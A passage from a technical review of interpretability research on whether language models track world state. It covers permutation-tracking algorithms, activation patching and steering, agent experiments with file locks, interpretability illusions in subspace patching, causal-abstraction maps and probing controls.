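The three tests target one suspected mechanism, whereas *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) makes various small changes to conversations between two people and checks whether models still answer yes-or-no questions correctly. One change turns "he didn't" into "he did" in an answer about whether Noah left oranges in the garage. Others swap two objects, alter a number, turn "all" into "some" or "and" into "or", substitute one object for another, or add a detail that conflicts with common sense. The researchers made the 500 conversations in the main set by hand.

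On the strictest measure, robust accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for the original conversation and every altered version of it. The table gives results in percent for five of the ten models.

| Model | Original | Altered | Robust | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 75.5 | 74.1 | 46.9 | 77.3 | 70.9 |
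| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 49.0 | 66.1 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5 | 72.1 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1 | 53.2 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 98.7 |

No model reached a robust accuracy of 50%. Vashistha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' internal picture of a conversation is brittle. But the models did almost as well on the altered conversations as on the originals, so the changes did not make the questions much harder. Robust accuracy is low largely because a model must answer correctly on the original and all its altered versions. Judging by the percentages, each original had about four altered versions, and a model with GPT-3.5's accuracy whose errors were independent would get all five right only 18% of the time.

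The models' answers also reflected many of the changes. When a change reversed the right answer, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite answered 74.8% of questions correctly. It would have got about a quarter of these right if it had responded only to the general content of the conversation and kept its original answers. This is evidence against prediction from document type alone, although a model could respond to the change from "didn't" to "did" without tracking the oranges.

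Much of the remaining error comes from a bias toward one answer. Llama-3.2-3B answered "no" to almost every question. Further training on 2,114 automatically altered conversations raised its robust accuracy from 20.4% to 49.0%. Its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" rose from 17.0% to 63.9%, so the gain may come mostly from answering "no" less often.

In a separate test of tracking, Vashistha and colleagues cut 15 conversations off at different points and asked ten models 364 questions about the people and objects mentioned so far. GPT-3.5 answered 86.0% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 85.2%. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

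### Does gathering the contents at question time count as tracking?

Mozer and colleagues distinguish looking up earlier words from maintaining a state, and they would say that a model that gathers information at question time does not maintain one. Such a model has to search the text again for each question, whereas a maintained state would be available for every later question. Tang and colleagues likewise point out that a running record would give immediate access to the contents of any box.

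A model also cannot look up a state that the text never gave. In one of Mozer and colleagues' examples, a user asks a version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100. The model says the number is lower than 60 and lower than 41, and then says it is higher than 70. No number fits all three answers. The model could still have played consistently by working out the possible range from its earlier replies, so the example shows a failure to gather that information as well as a failure to keep a number in mind.

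The removal tag is also evidence against tracked world state. When the jar is taken out of Box 2, CodeLlama-13B mostly marks the word "jar" as removed instead of updating the contents of the box. This gives the right answer only when there is one jar and it is never put back.

On the other side, Kim and Schuster note that a transformer can look back at the whole text, and that the fair comparison is with a person who may reread the description after hearing the question. If someone checks the instructions and correctly reports what is in Box 2, it would be strange to say that they had failed to work out its current state. Mozer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a series of updates sometimes reduces to a single function $g$ of the starting state and all the text after it,

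$$s_t=g(s_0,x_{1:t}).$$

A model that computes $g$ correctly has the right state, whether or not it ever represented the earlier states. Othello-GPT also works out its board without updating the previous one move by move, and editing its internal board changes its predictions as it should. The main difference may be that Othello-GPT needs the board to predict every move, while a model reading a boxes text has little use for the contents of Box 2 until it reaches the question about them.

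If a tracked state is a representation of what is currently true that changes with the reported events, then the contents the model assembles at the last word qualify when they are correct. They are not a running record, though, in which one edit would change every later answer about the box. Editing the vector at the last word of a question affects only that answer, so an experimenter who wants a lasting change has to edit the sentences from which the model gathers its information, as Tang and colleagues did with the tag.

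The basic boxes task can't show how much more than this a model can do, because a simple rule solves it: an object is in a box if the last sentence that names both leaves the object there. The rule also solves all three of Tang and colleagues' tests, and a model can follow it without tracking what the box held in between. The models don't reliably follow even this rule, which is a more selective form of the recency shortcut.

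The rule fails when an operation moves "the contents of Box 1" without naming them. The correct answer then depends on what was in Box 1 at that moment, which may no longer match the initial description. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell towards the baseline on texts with such operations. A T5 model that Kim and Schuster trained on them did only slightly worse than on the basic task, but nearly all its errors involved these operations. Tang and colleagues' texts named every object that moved, so it is unknown whether their models would represent a box's intermediate contents if the answer depended on them.

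## Tasks in which no recent word gives the answer: permutations and file locks

The rule that solves the basic boxes task, which is to find the last sentence naming both the object and the box, is useless when the instructions name positions instead of objects. Suppose an apple, a book and a cup stand in a row, ABC for short, and the text continues:

*Swap the second and third objects. Rotate the row so that the last object comes first. Swap the first two objects.*

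The row becomes ACB, then BAC, then ABC again. If the first instruction had been "Swap the first two objects", the row would have become BAC, then CBA, then BCA. Changing only that instruction would have put every object in a different final position.

Each rearrangement, or permutation, can be undone, so two rows that differ before an instruction still differ after it. Changing any single instruction therefore changes the final row. If the instructions are random and all six permutations are equally likely, a model that misses even one instruction can only guess among all six rows. In the boxes task, a model can often miss an operation and still answer correctly, because most operations don't affect the box in the question. Random sequences of permutations also all look alike, so a model can't infer the answer from the type of text either.

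### What counting swaps gives away

A partial shortcut remains. A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd otherwise. Rotating three objects takes two swaps, so it is even. The parity of the final row is the sum of the parities of the instructions:

$$\epsilon(s_t)=\sum_i \epsilon(a_i) \bmod 2,$$

where $a_i$ is an instruction, $s_t$ is the row after all of them, and $\epsilon$ is 0 for even and 1 for odd. In the example the sum is 1 + 0 + 1, which is even, so the final row must be ABC, BCA or CAB. It can't be ACB, BAC or CBA.

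A model that only counted odd instructions would therefore guess among three arrangements instead of six and be right a third of the time. With five objects, parity narrows 120 arrangements to 60, so guessing would still succeed less than 2% of the time.

Parity doesn't depend on the order of the instructions. Moving the rotation to the end of the example gives ACB, then CAB, then BCA, so the final row is different but has the same parity. The shortcut resembles guessing the genre from the vocabulary, since both need only word counts. But a model still has to count every odd instruction in the text, not just those in the last few.

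### Combining instructions in groups

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues trained transformers to output the arrangement of three or five objects after each permutation in a random sequence of 100. Most experiments started from a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The five-object version is of wider interest because many other tracking problems, such as evaluating a logical expression, can in theory be turned into it.

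Like Othello-GPT, this Pythia model has too few layers (12) to apply the steps one at a time. It can save layers by combining neighbouring permutations first. In the example, rotating the last item to the front and then swapping positions 1 and 2 has the same effect as swapping positions 2 and 3. That undoes the first instruction, so the row must end as it began. If each layer joins two neighbouring groups, then after layer $l$ the vector at position $t$ covers the last $2^l$ permutations:

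$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t.$$

Seven layers are enough for 128 permutations. Mozer and colleagues describe the same scheme for finding the parity of a string of zeros and ones, first over pairs of digits and then over groups of four. The vectors in the middle layers represent what a stretch of text would do to any row, not the row at some earlier moment.

Li and colleagues found that the trained models used one of two algorithms. The first, the associative algorithm, is the grouping scheme just described. In the second, the parity-associative algorithm, the model computes the parity of the row in its early layers and works out the rest by grouping. They found no evidence that any model applied the permutations one at a time or all at once.

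### Patching longer and longer prefixes

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation, then patched a prefix of the sequence, one layer at a time. While the effect of the first permutation is still at the start of the text, patching a short prefix is enough to change the answer. Once a layer has moved that effect to a later position, the patched prefix has to reach that position. The table gives the shortest prefix needed to change the answer in idealised models reading eight permutations.

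| Where the patch is made | One permutation at a time | In groups | All at once, in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| After layer 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In some of the trained models, the necessary prefix grew exponentially with depth, as it does in the "groups" column. In the others, it grew this way when the donor's and recipient's final rows had the same parity. When the parities differed, many patches in the middle layers had only part of their effect, and the model gave answers of the wrong parity. The early layers had already moved the parity to the end of the sequence, beyond the patched prefix, but had not yet moved the rest of the information there.

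A patch of this kind can produce an answer that belongs to neither text. In the three-object models that computed parity separately, the vectors for the six rows formed a triangular prism. The even rows were at one end and the odd rows at the other, so each long edge joined an even row to an odd one. Suppose one edge joins ABC to BAC and another joins BCA to CBA. If the donor ends with ABC and the recipient with CBA, moving the edge but not the parity gives BAC. (Which rows shared an edge varied between models.)

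Li and colleagues also trained separate linear probes to read the arrangement and its parity at each layer. The probe results matched the patching results on which algorithm each model used. In every model, accuracy for the arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, the parity probes could read parity from early layers on. At about the second layer of the three-object models, the arrangement probes gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if only its parity was available. In the associative models, linear probes could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all, even though the arrangement determines it.

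The attention heads provide further evidence. In parity-associative models for three objects, one head gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative models, no head did so at more than 6% of lengths. Li and colleagues caution that all these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm, and the real computation is probably messier.

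### Longer sequences and earlier training

The models were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, 100 permutations, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98%. In associative models, this length was the same for the arrangement and its parity. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the arrangement wrong, and they generally failed on shorter sequences than the associative models did. Depth is probably not the limit, since a 12-layer model that grouped permutations ideally could handle 4,096 of them.

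The difference also appeared when Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on progressively longer sequences. All five mastered sequences of 25 permutations. The two that learned the associative algorithm could also handle sequences of 50, which they had not trained on, but the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm could not.

Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training data can switch it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity-associative one. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining tended to learn the parity-associative one. The number of parameters had little effect.

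Li and colleagues could also steer a model towards one algorithm with an intermediate task. Models first trained to predict only the parity of a sequence went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even if they were pretrained Pythia models. To steer models towards the associative algorithm instead, the researchers generated documents whose "words" were the six permutations of three objects. Each document mixed four topics, in which different words were common. The mix of topics is a document-type latent, and the documents have no state to track. Models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm, whereas documents made of random permutations had no such effect. This result is surprising, because practice with word frequencies might be expected to encourage a shortcut based on counting, and the reason for it is unclear.

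In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues wrote the three-object task as English instructions like those in the example. A pretrained Pythia model showed signs of the parity-associative algorithm, and one without pretraining looked more associative, which reverses the usual pattern for Pythia. Both models still combined the instructions in groups. But all of these models were trained on the task itself, so the results don't establish what an ordinary language model does when it reads a story.

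### Applying the next move to an edited state

The prefix patches change an instruction at the start, and the model then computes the consequences. They don't test whether a model would apply the next instruction correctly to a state that an experimenter had edited. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to write down the current state after each move, then edited the vector at one of these written states.

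In one version of the task, the states are the quaternions 1, *i*, *j* and *k* and their negatives. Multiplying *i* by *j* gives *k*, but multiplying *j* by *i* gives −*k*. The letter therefore depends only on which moves the text contains, while the sign also depends on their order. Shih and colleagues changed the sign in the model's vector but not in the text. If the model works from the edited state, its next sign should be the result of applying the next move to that state.

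This happened in 80% of the quaternion cases and 91% of cases with another group of eight states. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. The edit might still have supplied the next answer rather than a state, so Shih and colleagues also inserted a vector from another text where a different move had led to the opposite next sign. For quaternions, the model followed the move in its own text 80% of the time and the other text's continuation 20% of the time.

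The Othello experiments measured a flip's effect only on the next move, but here the effect could last longer. When the model wrote the states itself in the second group, it followed the edited branch about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. The effect was less persistent with quaternions. The edited vector belongs to a word that states the sign, so the edit is close to replacing that word. Even so, the text did not give the next state, so the model had to combine the new sign with a move to get it.

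### Answering a question and choosing a command

An agent that writes nothing down has to work out the current state from the events. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B a small file system with three log files and a report. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The text first lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches one file from locked to unlocked or the reverse, and the text names the file but doesn't say whether it is now locked.

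If a file's lock has only been toggled since the text last stated its value, an odd number of toggles leaves it with the opposite value and an even number leaves it with the same one. A lock has only two values, so parity fully determines its value and is not just a shortcut.

Mouseli and Moayedi first patched pairs of prompts that differed in one word, the initial value of a file's lock. Nothing later in the text toggled this lock or repeated its value. They followed the same history with either a question about whether the file was locked or a request for a command. For the question, they measured how much more likely "locked" was than "unlocked". For the command, they measured the probability of moving the file. A score of 1 again means the full effect.

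In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, patching the question recovered up to 0.72 of the effect on the answer. Patching the history after the word that stated the lock recovered at most 0.19 of that effect, but up to 0.57 of the effect on the command. Results for Qwen3.5-9B were similar. The model seems to gather the lock's value when asked for it, much as the models in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* did with the contents of a box. The command seems to depend more directly on the history.

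In related experiments, Mouseli and Moayedi patched only one direction at the last token of the prompt. When they calculated this direction as the average difference between the two versions just before the model answered the question, patching it had nearly the full effect on the answer. Directions for the answer had almost no effect on the command, recovering at most 0.02, but a direction calculated from the command prompts recovered most of the effect of patching the whole vector at that token.

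Steering one of the answer directions could therefore make the model say that a file is unlocked without making it any more likely to move the file. The state is decodable, but those directions do not drive the action. The command may still depend on the lock through other directions, and the patches to the history suggest that it does. The answer directions also come from a point where the next word is "locked" or "unlocked", so they may partly represent those words. A fairer test would find a direction for the lock at the earlier positions that affect the command and edit it there.

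Even the answer directions were hard to find by decoding. An ordinary probe at the last token of the question distinguished locked from unlocked files almost perfectly, but patching along its direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the answer. Emneby and colleagues found the same failure in the Mess3 network.

### When the value is out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often a locked file got a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last stated value was still correct and 0.28 when the lock had been toggled an odd number of times. A score this far below chance means that the model tended to repeat the old value.

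The commands showed the same problem. In some pairs with a toggle, both the answer and the command followed the old value. Patching the history of these pairs recovered 0.81 of the difference between the commands in Qwen3-8B and 0.86 in Qwen3.5-9B. The patches moved information that strongly affected the command, but that information was out of date. A large patching effect alone is therefore not evidence that a model tracks the current state.

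A model can have the correct state and still issue an unsafe command. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it made 112 attempts to move or delete locked log files. In 106 of them, the file's last stated value was "locked" and no toggle had followed. The model answers questions about such files almost perfectly. When Mouseli and Moayedi put an accurate table of all the locks just before the command, the share of attempts aimed at locked files fell from 49% to 32%, but the model tried to move more files, so the number of violations did not fall.

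### What written reasoning changes

Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, reduced violations much more. The table gives the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file in which the file was locked.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Reasoning each turn, then deleted | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
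| Reasoning deleted, short replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| All reasoning kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Most of the benefit remains when the agent loses its earlier reasoning, so most of it comes from reasoning at the moment of action. Old notes help more in longer episodes, but a later lock or unlock can make them wrong. When Qwen3-8B had a correct note that a file was unlocked and the next event locked the file, it still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without new reasoning and in 21 with it.

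Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots did not reproduce the benefit, so it does not come from the extra text. Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the content of the reasoning affects the command. They paired histories that gave a file different opening values and then toggled the value once, and they gave each history the reasoning the model had written for the other. The table shows how many times each model tried to move the file, out of 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

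| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, now locked | Qwen3-8B, now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Written for this history | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other history | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, both models moved locked files more often than unlocked ones, as expected if they used the old value. Reasoning reversed this for Qwen3-8B, and exchanging the reasoning restored the original pattern. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning prevented most of the unsafe moves but did not increase the number of correct ones, so the results give little evidence that it had worked out the new value.

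Qwen3-8B seems to follow the plan in its reasoning more than the facts stated there. In pairs without a toggle, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the explicit statements about the lock in finished reasoning, such as "locked" to "unlocked". This changed whether the model moved the file in only one case across both models. Exchanging the whole reasoning text led Qwen3-8B to move the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with none when it used its own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly reports that transplanted reasoning gave the action it favoured a probability of 60 to 67%.

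Reasoning can still produce the wrong state. In all 21 cases where Qwen3-8B reasoned and then moved the newly locked file, that file had toggled before. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had toggled "again" and still concluded that it was unlocked. In a repeat of the experiment, labelling each announcement with the command it followed reduced such moves from 26 to 13 of 75. The labels did not include lock values, so the model had probably been confusing separate toggles of the same file and losing count.

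## What a successful edit leaves undecided

An edit succeeds when the model's predictions change as they should if the described world were different. Even then, it can be unclear what the experimenter has edited. A chess edit might only have stopped the model from moving a piece, a patch can move a pointer instead of a fact, and a direction for whether a file is locked can control the model's answer but not the command it writes. These doubts are specific to particular experiments, but others apply to almost any edit, including one that changes every prediction correctly.

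### Pathways the model does not normally use

Patching a single direction can change a model's output through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three internal numbers, $h=(x,0,x)$, and computes the output

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3,$$

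which equals $x$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$ and the expected output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(3,2,1)$, and the output is also $2\times2+1=5$. This patch takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and adds half of it to $h_2$. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the direction normally carries the input.

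For a patch to work, activity along the patched direction must differ between donor and recipient, and changing it must be able to affect the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions that each meet only one. Transformers have many directions that can vary without affecting the output in their feedforward networks, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. In GPT-2 Small, each feedforward network has 3,072 units that write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the units' activity, or three quarters, have no effect on the output.

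Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model should name Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The feedforward network of layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

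Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that network that affects the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have a chosen effect when patched. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original logit difference, and how often the answer switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

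| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feedforward network, all units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feedforward direction gets most of its effect from a "disconnected" part, which cannot affect the output by itself, and patching all the feedforward units does not help. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. Some later component reads every direction in the residual stream, so "disconnected" there means only that the three main heads that pick the name don't read that part. Makelov and colleagues also found a feedforward direction with a stronger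 effect after replacing the network's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can also reject a faithful direction. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of $h_3$ leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, although $h_3$ plainly carries the input.

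The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line through the remainder, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1, and this raises the output to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The test still fails because the misleading direction also gives an output of 5 after rescaling. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves that same direction. The example therefore explains the problem well but can't be used to check the test.

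Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that real inputs produce only some of the possible vectors, and that those vectors can vary along directions that don't affect later components. A genuine representation can therefore have a disconnected part, so they reject the word "illusion". They also count switching only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that if edits to three components each removed half of the preference, together they would reliably switch the answer.

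Despite their disagreement, both groups place the signal in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they could switch about 70% of answers by editing the residual stream after layer 8, but only about 4% by editing that layer's feedforward network, which they say has hardly any information about the names' order.

Most edits to tracked state are in the residual stream too. Makelov and colleagues consider patches there less prone to the problem, because every update to a position passes through the stream and no earlier component can bypass the patch. Replacing a whole vector, as in the main patches on the stories about drinks, cannot cause this error. In the tiny network, it gives $(5,0,5)$, where the dormant number is still zero. Steering can still activate a dormant direction. An experimenter can check for this by testing whether the part of the edit that affects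 the output also differs between ordinary texts that describe different states.

### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search belongs to an approach called causal abstraction. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to part of the network, and test whether patching that part changes the output as changing the variable would. An alignment map $\varphi$ translates the network's vectors into new coordinates, in which each variable has its own block. To edit a variable, researchers replace its block in $\varphi(h_{\text{recipient}})$ with the block from $\varphi(h_{\text{donor}})$, then apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to the original coordinates. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, this is the same as patching a set of directions.

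Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on $\varphi$, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different vectors, and that each layer has, for every possible output, a vector that produces it. The network must also have enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, a sufficiently complex map can identify both inputs from their vectors, compute the algorithm's answer after the edit, and return a vector that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

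They also trained such maps on the two-name task, with an algorithm whose only variable was the order of the names. The most flexible maps made the edits work 100% of the time on Pythia models with random weights. These maps also fitted the algorithm to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less accurately than to the untrained models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but a flexible map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only when the model was fully trained, so their success at least followed the model's ability.

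A successful edit is therefore much more informative when the map is limited to linear functions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg ask for two simple functions, fixed in advance, one from the network's vectors to the proposed state and one from the world to that state. Without the restriction on the second function, an experimenter could call whatever the network computes a fact about the world. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple a function must be, and point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes.

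An analysis limited to linear maps can miss real structure, since small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in a form that no linear map captures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions this case, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also connect causally unrelated features. When a rotation was combined with a further linear map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

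Testing the map on new inputs is another useful restriction, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will generalise. However, an ordinary test set is too easy, because their maps reached 100% on untrained models when tested on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. A harder test would fit the map on one kind of text and apply it to another, or to states that no text can produce.

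The Othello edits do well by this standard. Distributed alignment search trains its map directly to make edits produce the desired outputs, whereas even the non-linear Othello probes were trained only to read the board from the model's activations during ordinary games. The probes therefore could not have learned to compensate if the model had no representation of the board. Edits made with them also worked for boards that no legal game can reach.

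### Unusual vectors and later repair

An edit can also produce vectors unlike any that arise when the model processes ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues' patch did this when it edited GPT-2's feedforward network along the trained direction. The network's output normally differs only slightly between the two orders of names, but after the patch it differed strongly and in the opposite direction. How a model responds to such a vector may reveal little about how it uses ordinary ones.

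Still, an edit can produce an unusual vector without being misleading. In the tiny network, the correct patch gives $(1,0,5)$. No input can produce this combination, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal, but each number has a value it takes in some ordinary run. The misleading patch gives $(3,2,1)$, which sets the dormant number $h_2$ to a value it never takes. An experimenter can therefore check whether the value along each edited direction stays within its range on real texts. This check requires an independent reason for choosing the directions, because Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the tiny network's internal numbers makes the misleading direction look faithful and the faithful one look misleading. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components.

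It is unclear whether experimenters should stay within the normal range. Wu and colleagues want to study the variation that real inputs cause, while Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest going beyond that range to establish that a representation has a causal role. An impossible Othello board is informative because no game produces it. But the model never had to learn to handle such a board, so a failed edit would have been weak evidence against tracking.

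Later layers may also undo an edit by copying back the original information, as they did with the Othello disc on C4. In other cases, a backup component takes over. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components of a language model became active after they disabled an earlier one. Wang and colleagues had already found such backup heads in the two-name task.

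Such self-repair can make an edit fail even though the model uses the edited state. Editing every later layer prevents some repairs, but it also overwrites more of the model's own computation. Editing once and then probing each later layer would be more informative. If the old state comes back, the model has undone the edit. If the new state persists and the output doesn't change, the model probably isn't using that representation at those layers.

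Random vectors are a common control for damage, but their effects vary. In the chess experiments by Davis and colleagues, random edits almost never changed the model's top move. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found the reverse in small language models they trained to play tic-tac-toe. Moving the middle-layer vectors along a direction for whose turn it was did not change the models' moves, while random vectors of the same length disrupted them. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models do not compute their moves from the turn direction. That is plausible, but later layers could also have reread whose turn it was from the prompt.

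### Words, positions and what the probe learned

An untrained model is the usual baseline for a probe, as in the Othello and chess experiments. But a better score on the trained model could mean only that training improved its record of words and their positions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also warn about representations that the task requires, and they call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can recover it from the output. The permutation models fail this condition because Li, Guo and Andreas trained them to output the arrangement of the objects. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about how a model computes a state than about whether it would track one without being trained to.

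Shuffling the training text separates events from document-type cues. A researcher trains one model on normal text, a second on text whose words are shuffled within each document, and a third on text whose words are shuffled across the whole collection. The second model can still learn which words occur together, which is often enough to identify the type of document, but it cannot learn the effects of events from their order. The third model's training text does not preserve even the typical vocabulary of each document. An effect that also appears in the second model is therefore poor evidence of tracked state.

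In a small, informal experiment with flight records, patching the phase of a flight (climb, cruise or descent) gave a gain of 0.47 with normal training, 0.31 with values shuffled within each flight, and 0 with values shuffled across all flights. This suggests that about two thirds of the effect requires no knowledge of the order of values within a flight. The same experimenter trained models on routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. Patching gave a gain of 0.94, of which about 0.74 was already present in the word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words before its first layer. Most of the patch's effect therefore amounted to replacing the word for the current place. These results call for caution because the models were tiny, an AI system wrote most of the code, and nobody seems to have repeated the work. Still, patching the embeddings is a control that takes little extra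 work and could be added to most of the experiments on language models.

Experiments also need to control for position in the sequence. The number of discs on an Othello board rises with every move, so a probe that detected only the length of the game could often predict correctly that a square is full. Comparing vectors from the same point in different games removes this clue. In a patching experiment, the donor and recipient should likewise have the same length and the same order of events, so that the patch doesn't also transfer information about position.

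Comparing a patch with one from a random input tests whether the patch transfers something specific. Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of tic-tac-toe boards that differed slightly but had different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, they replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from the paired board. The model then chose the paired board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

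Nagar and Tan infer that the patch transfers the content of the donor's board. Their control rules out general disruption, but the vector might hold only the chosen move this late in the network. An unrelated board usually has a different best move, so patching from it would fail to produce the paired move even if the patch transferred moves perfectly. A better control would use a very different board with the same best move. If this donor also switched the answer in about 66 cases, the patch would be transferring the chosen move rather than the board's content.

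#### Telling the model's knowledge from the probe's

Even a probe on a trained model may compute the state itself instead of reading it from the model, because researchers train the probe with the correct answers. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, proposed a control that changes the rules of the world. They studied a 350-million-parameter transformer trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training text gave the grid before and after the program but not the states in between, which the probe had to recover.

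Let $A(m,r)$ be the probe's accuracy when the model learned from texts that follow rules $m$ and the researchers train and score the probe on states that follow rules $r$. Let $T$ be the true rules and $B$ an altered version. The model's contribution is then

$$A(T,T)-A(B,T),$$

but measuring it directly would require training a second model on the altered world. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing altered rules for which $A(T,B)\geq A(B,T)$. It then follows that

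$$A(T,T)-A(B,T)\;\geq\;A(T,T)-A(T,B).$$

The right-hand side needs only one model and two probes. If it is positive, the model must have contributed. (A second condition, $A(B,B)\geq A(T,T)$, ensures that the result does not depend on which rules count as the altered ones.)

For example, the altered rules could exchange "turn left" and "turn right". If the data treat left and right alike, the two worlds are mirror images and equally hard, so the conditions hold. A probe that computed the states from the program's words alone should learn either set of rules equally well. If the probe does better with the true rules, the model's vectors helped. Jin and Rinard report evidence that their model had learned the hidden states and that its representations worked for new sequences of actions. The method requires known rules that can be altered, which most ordinary text doesn't have, and it can't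 show that the model uses the states it represents.

### Local success and an incoherent whole

A model can pass many separate tests of its state and still lack a consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The state is the current intersection and the destination. Predicting a legal next turn is an easy test because it requires knowing little about the nearby streets.

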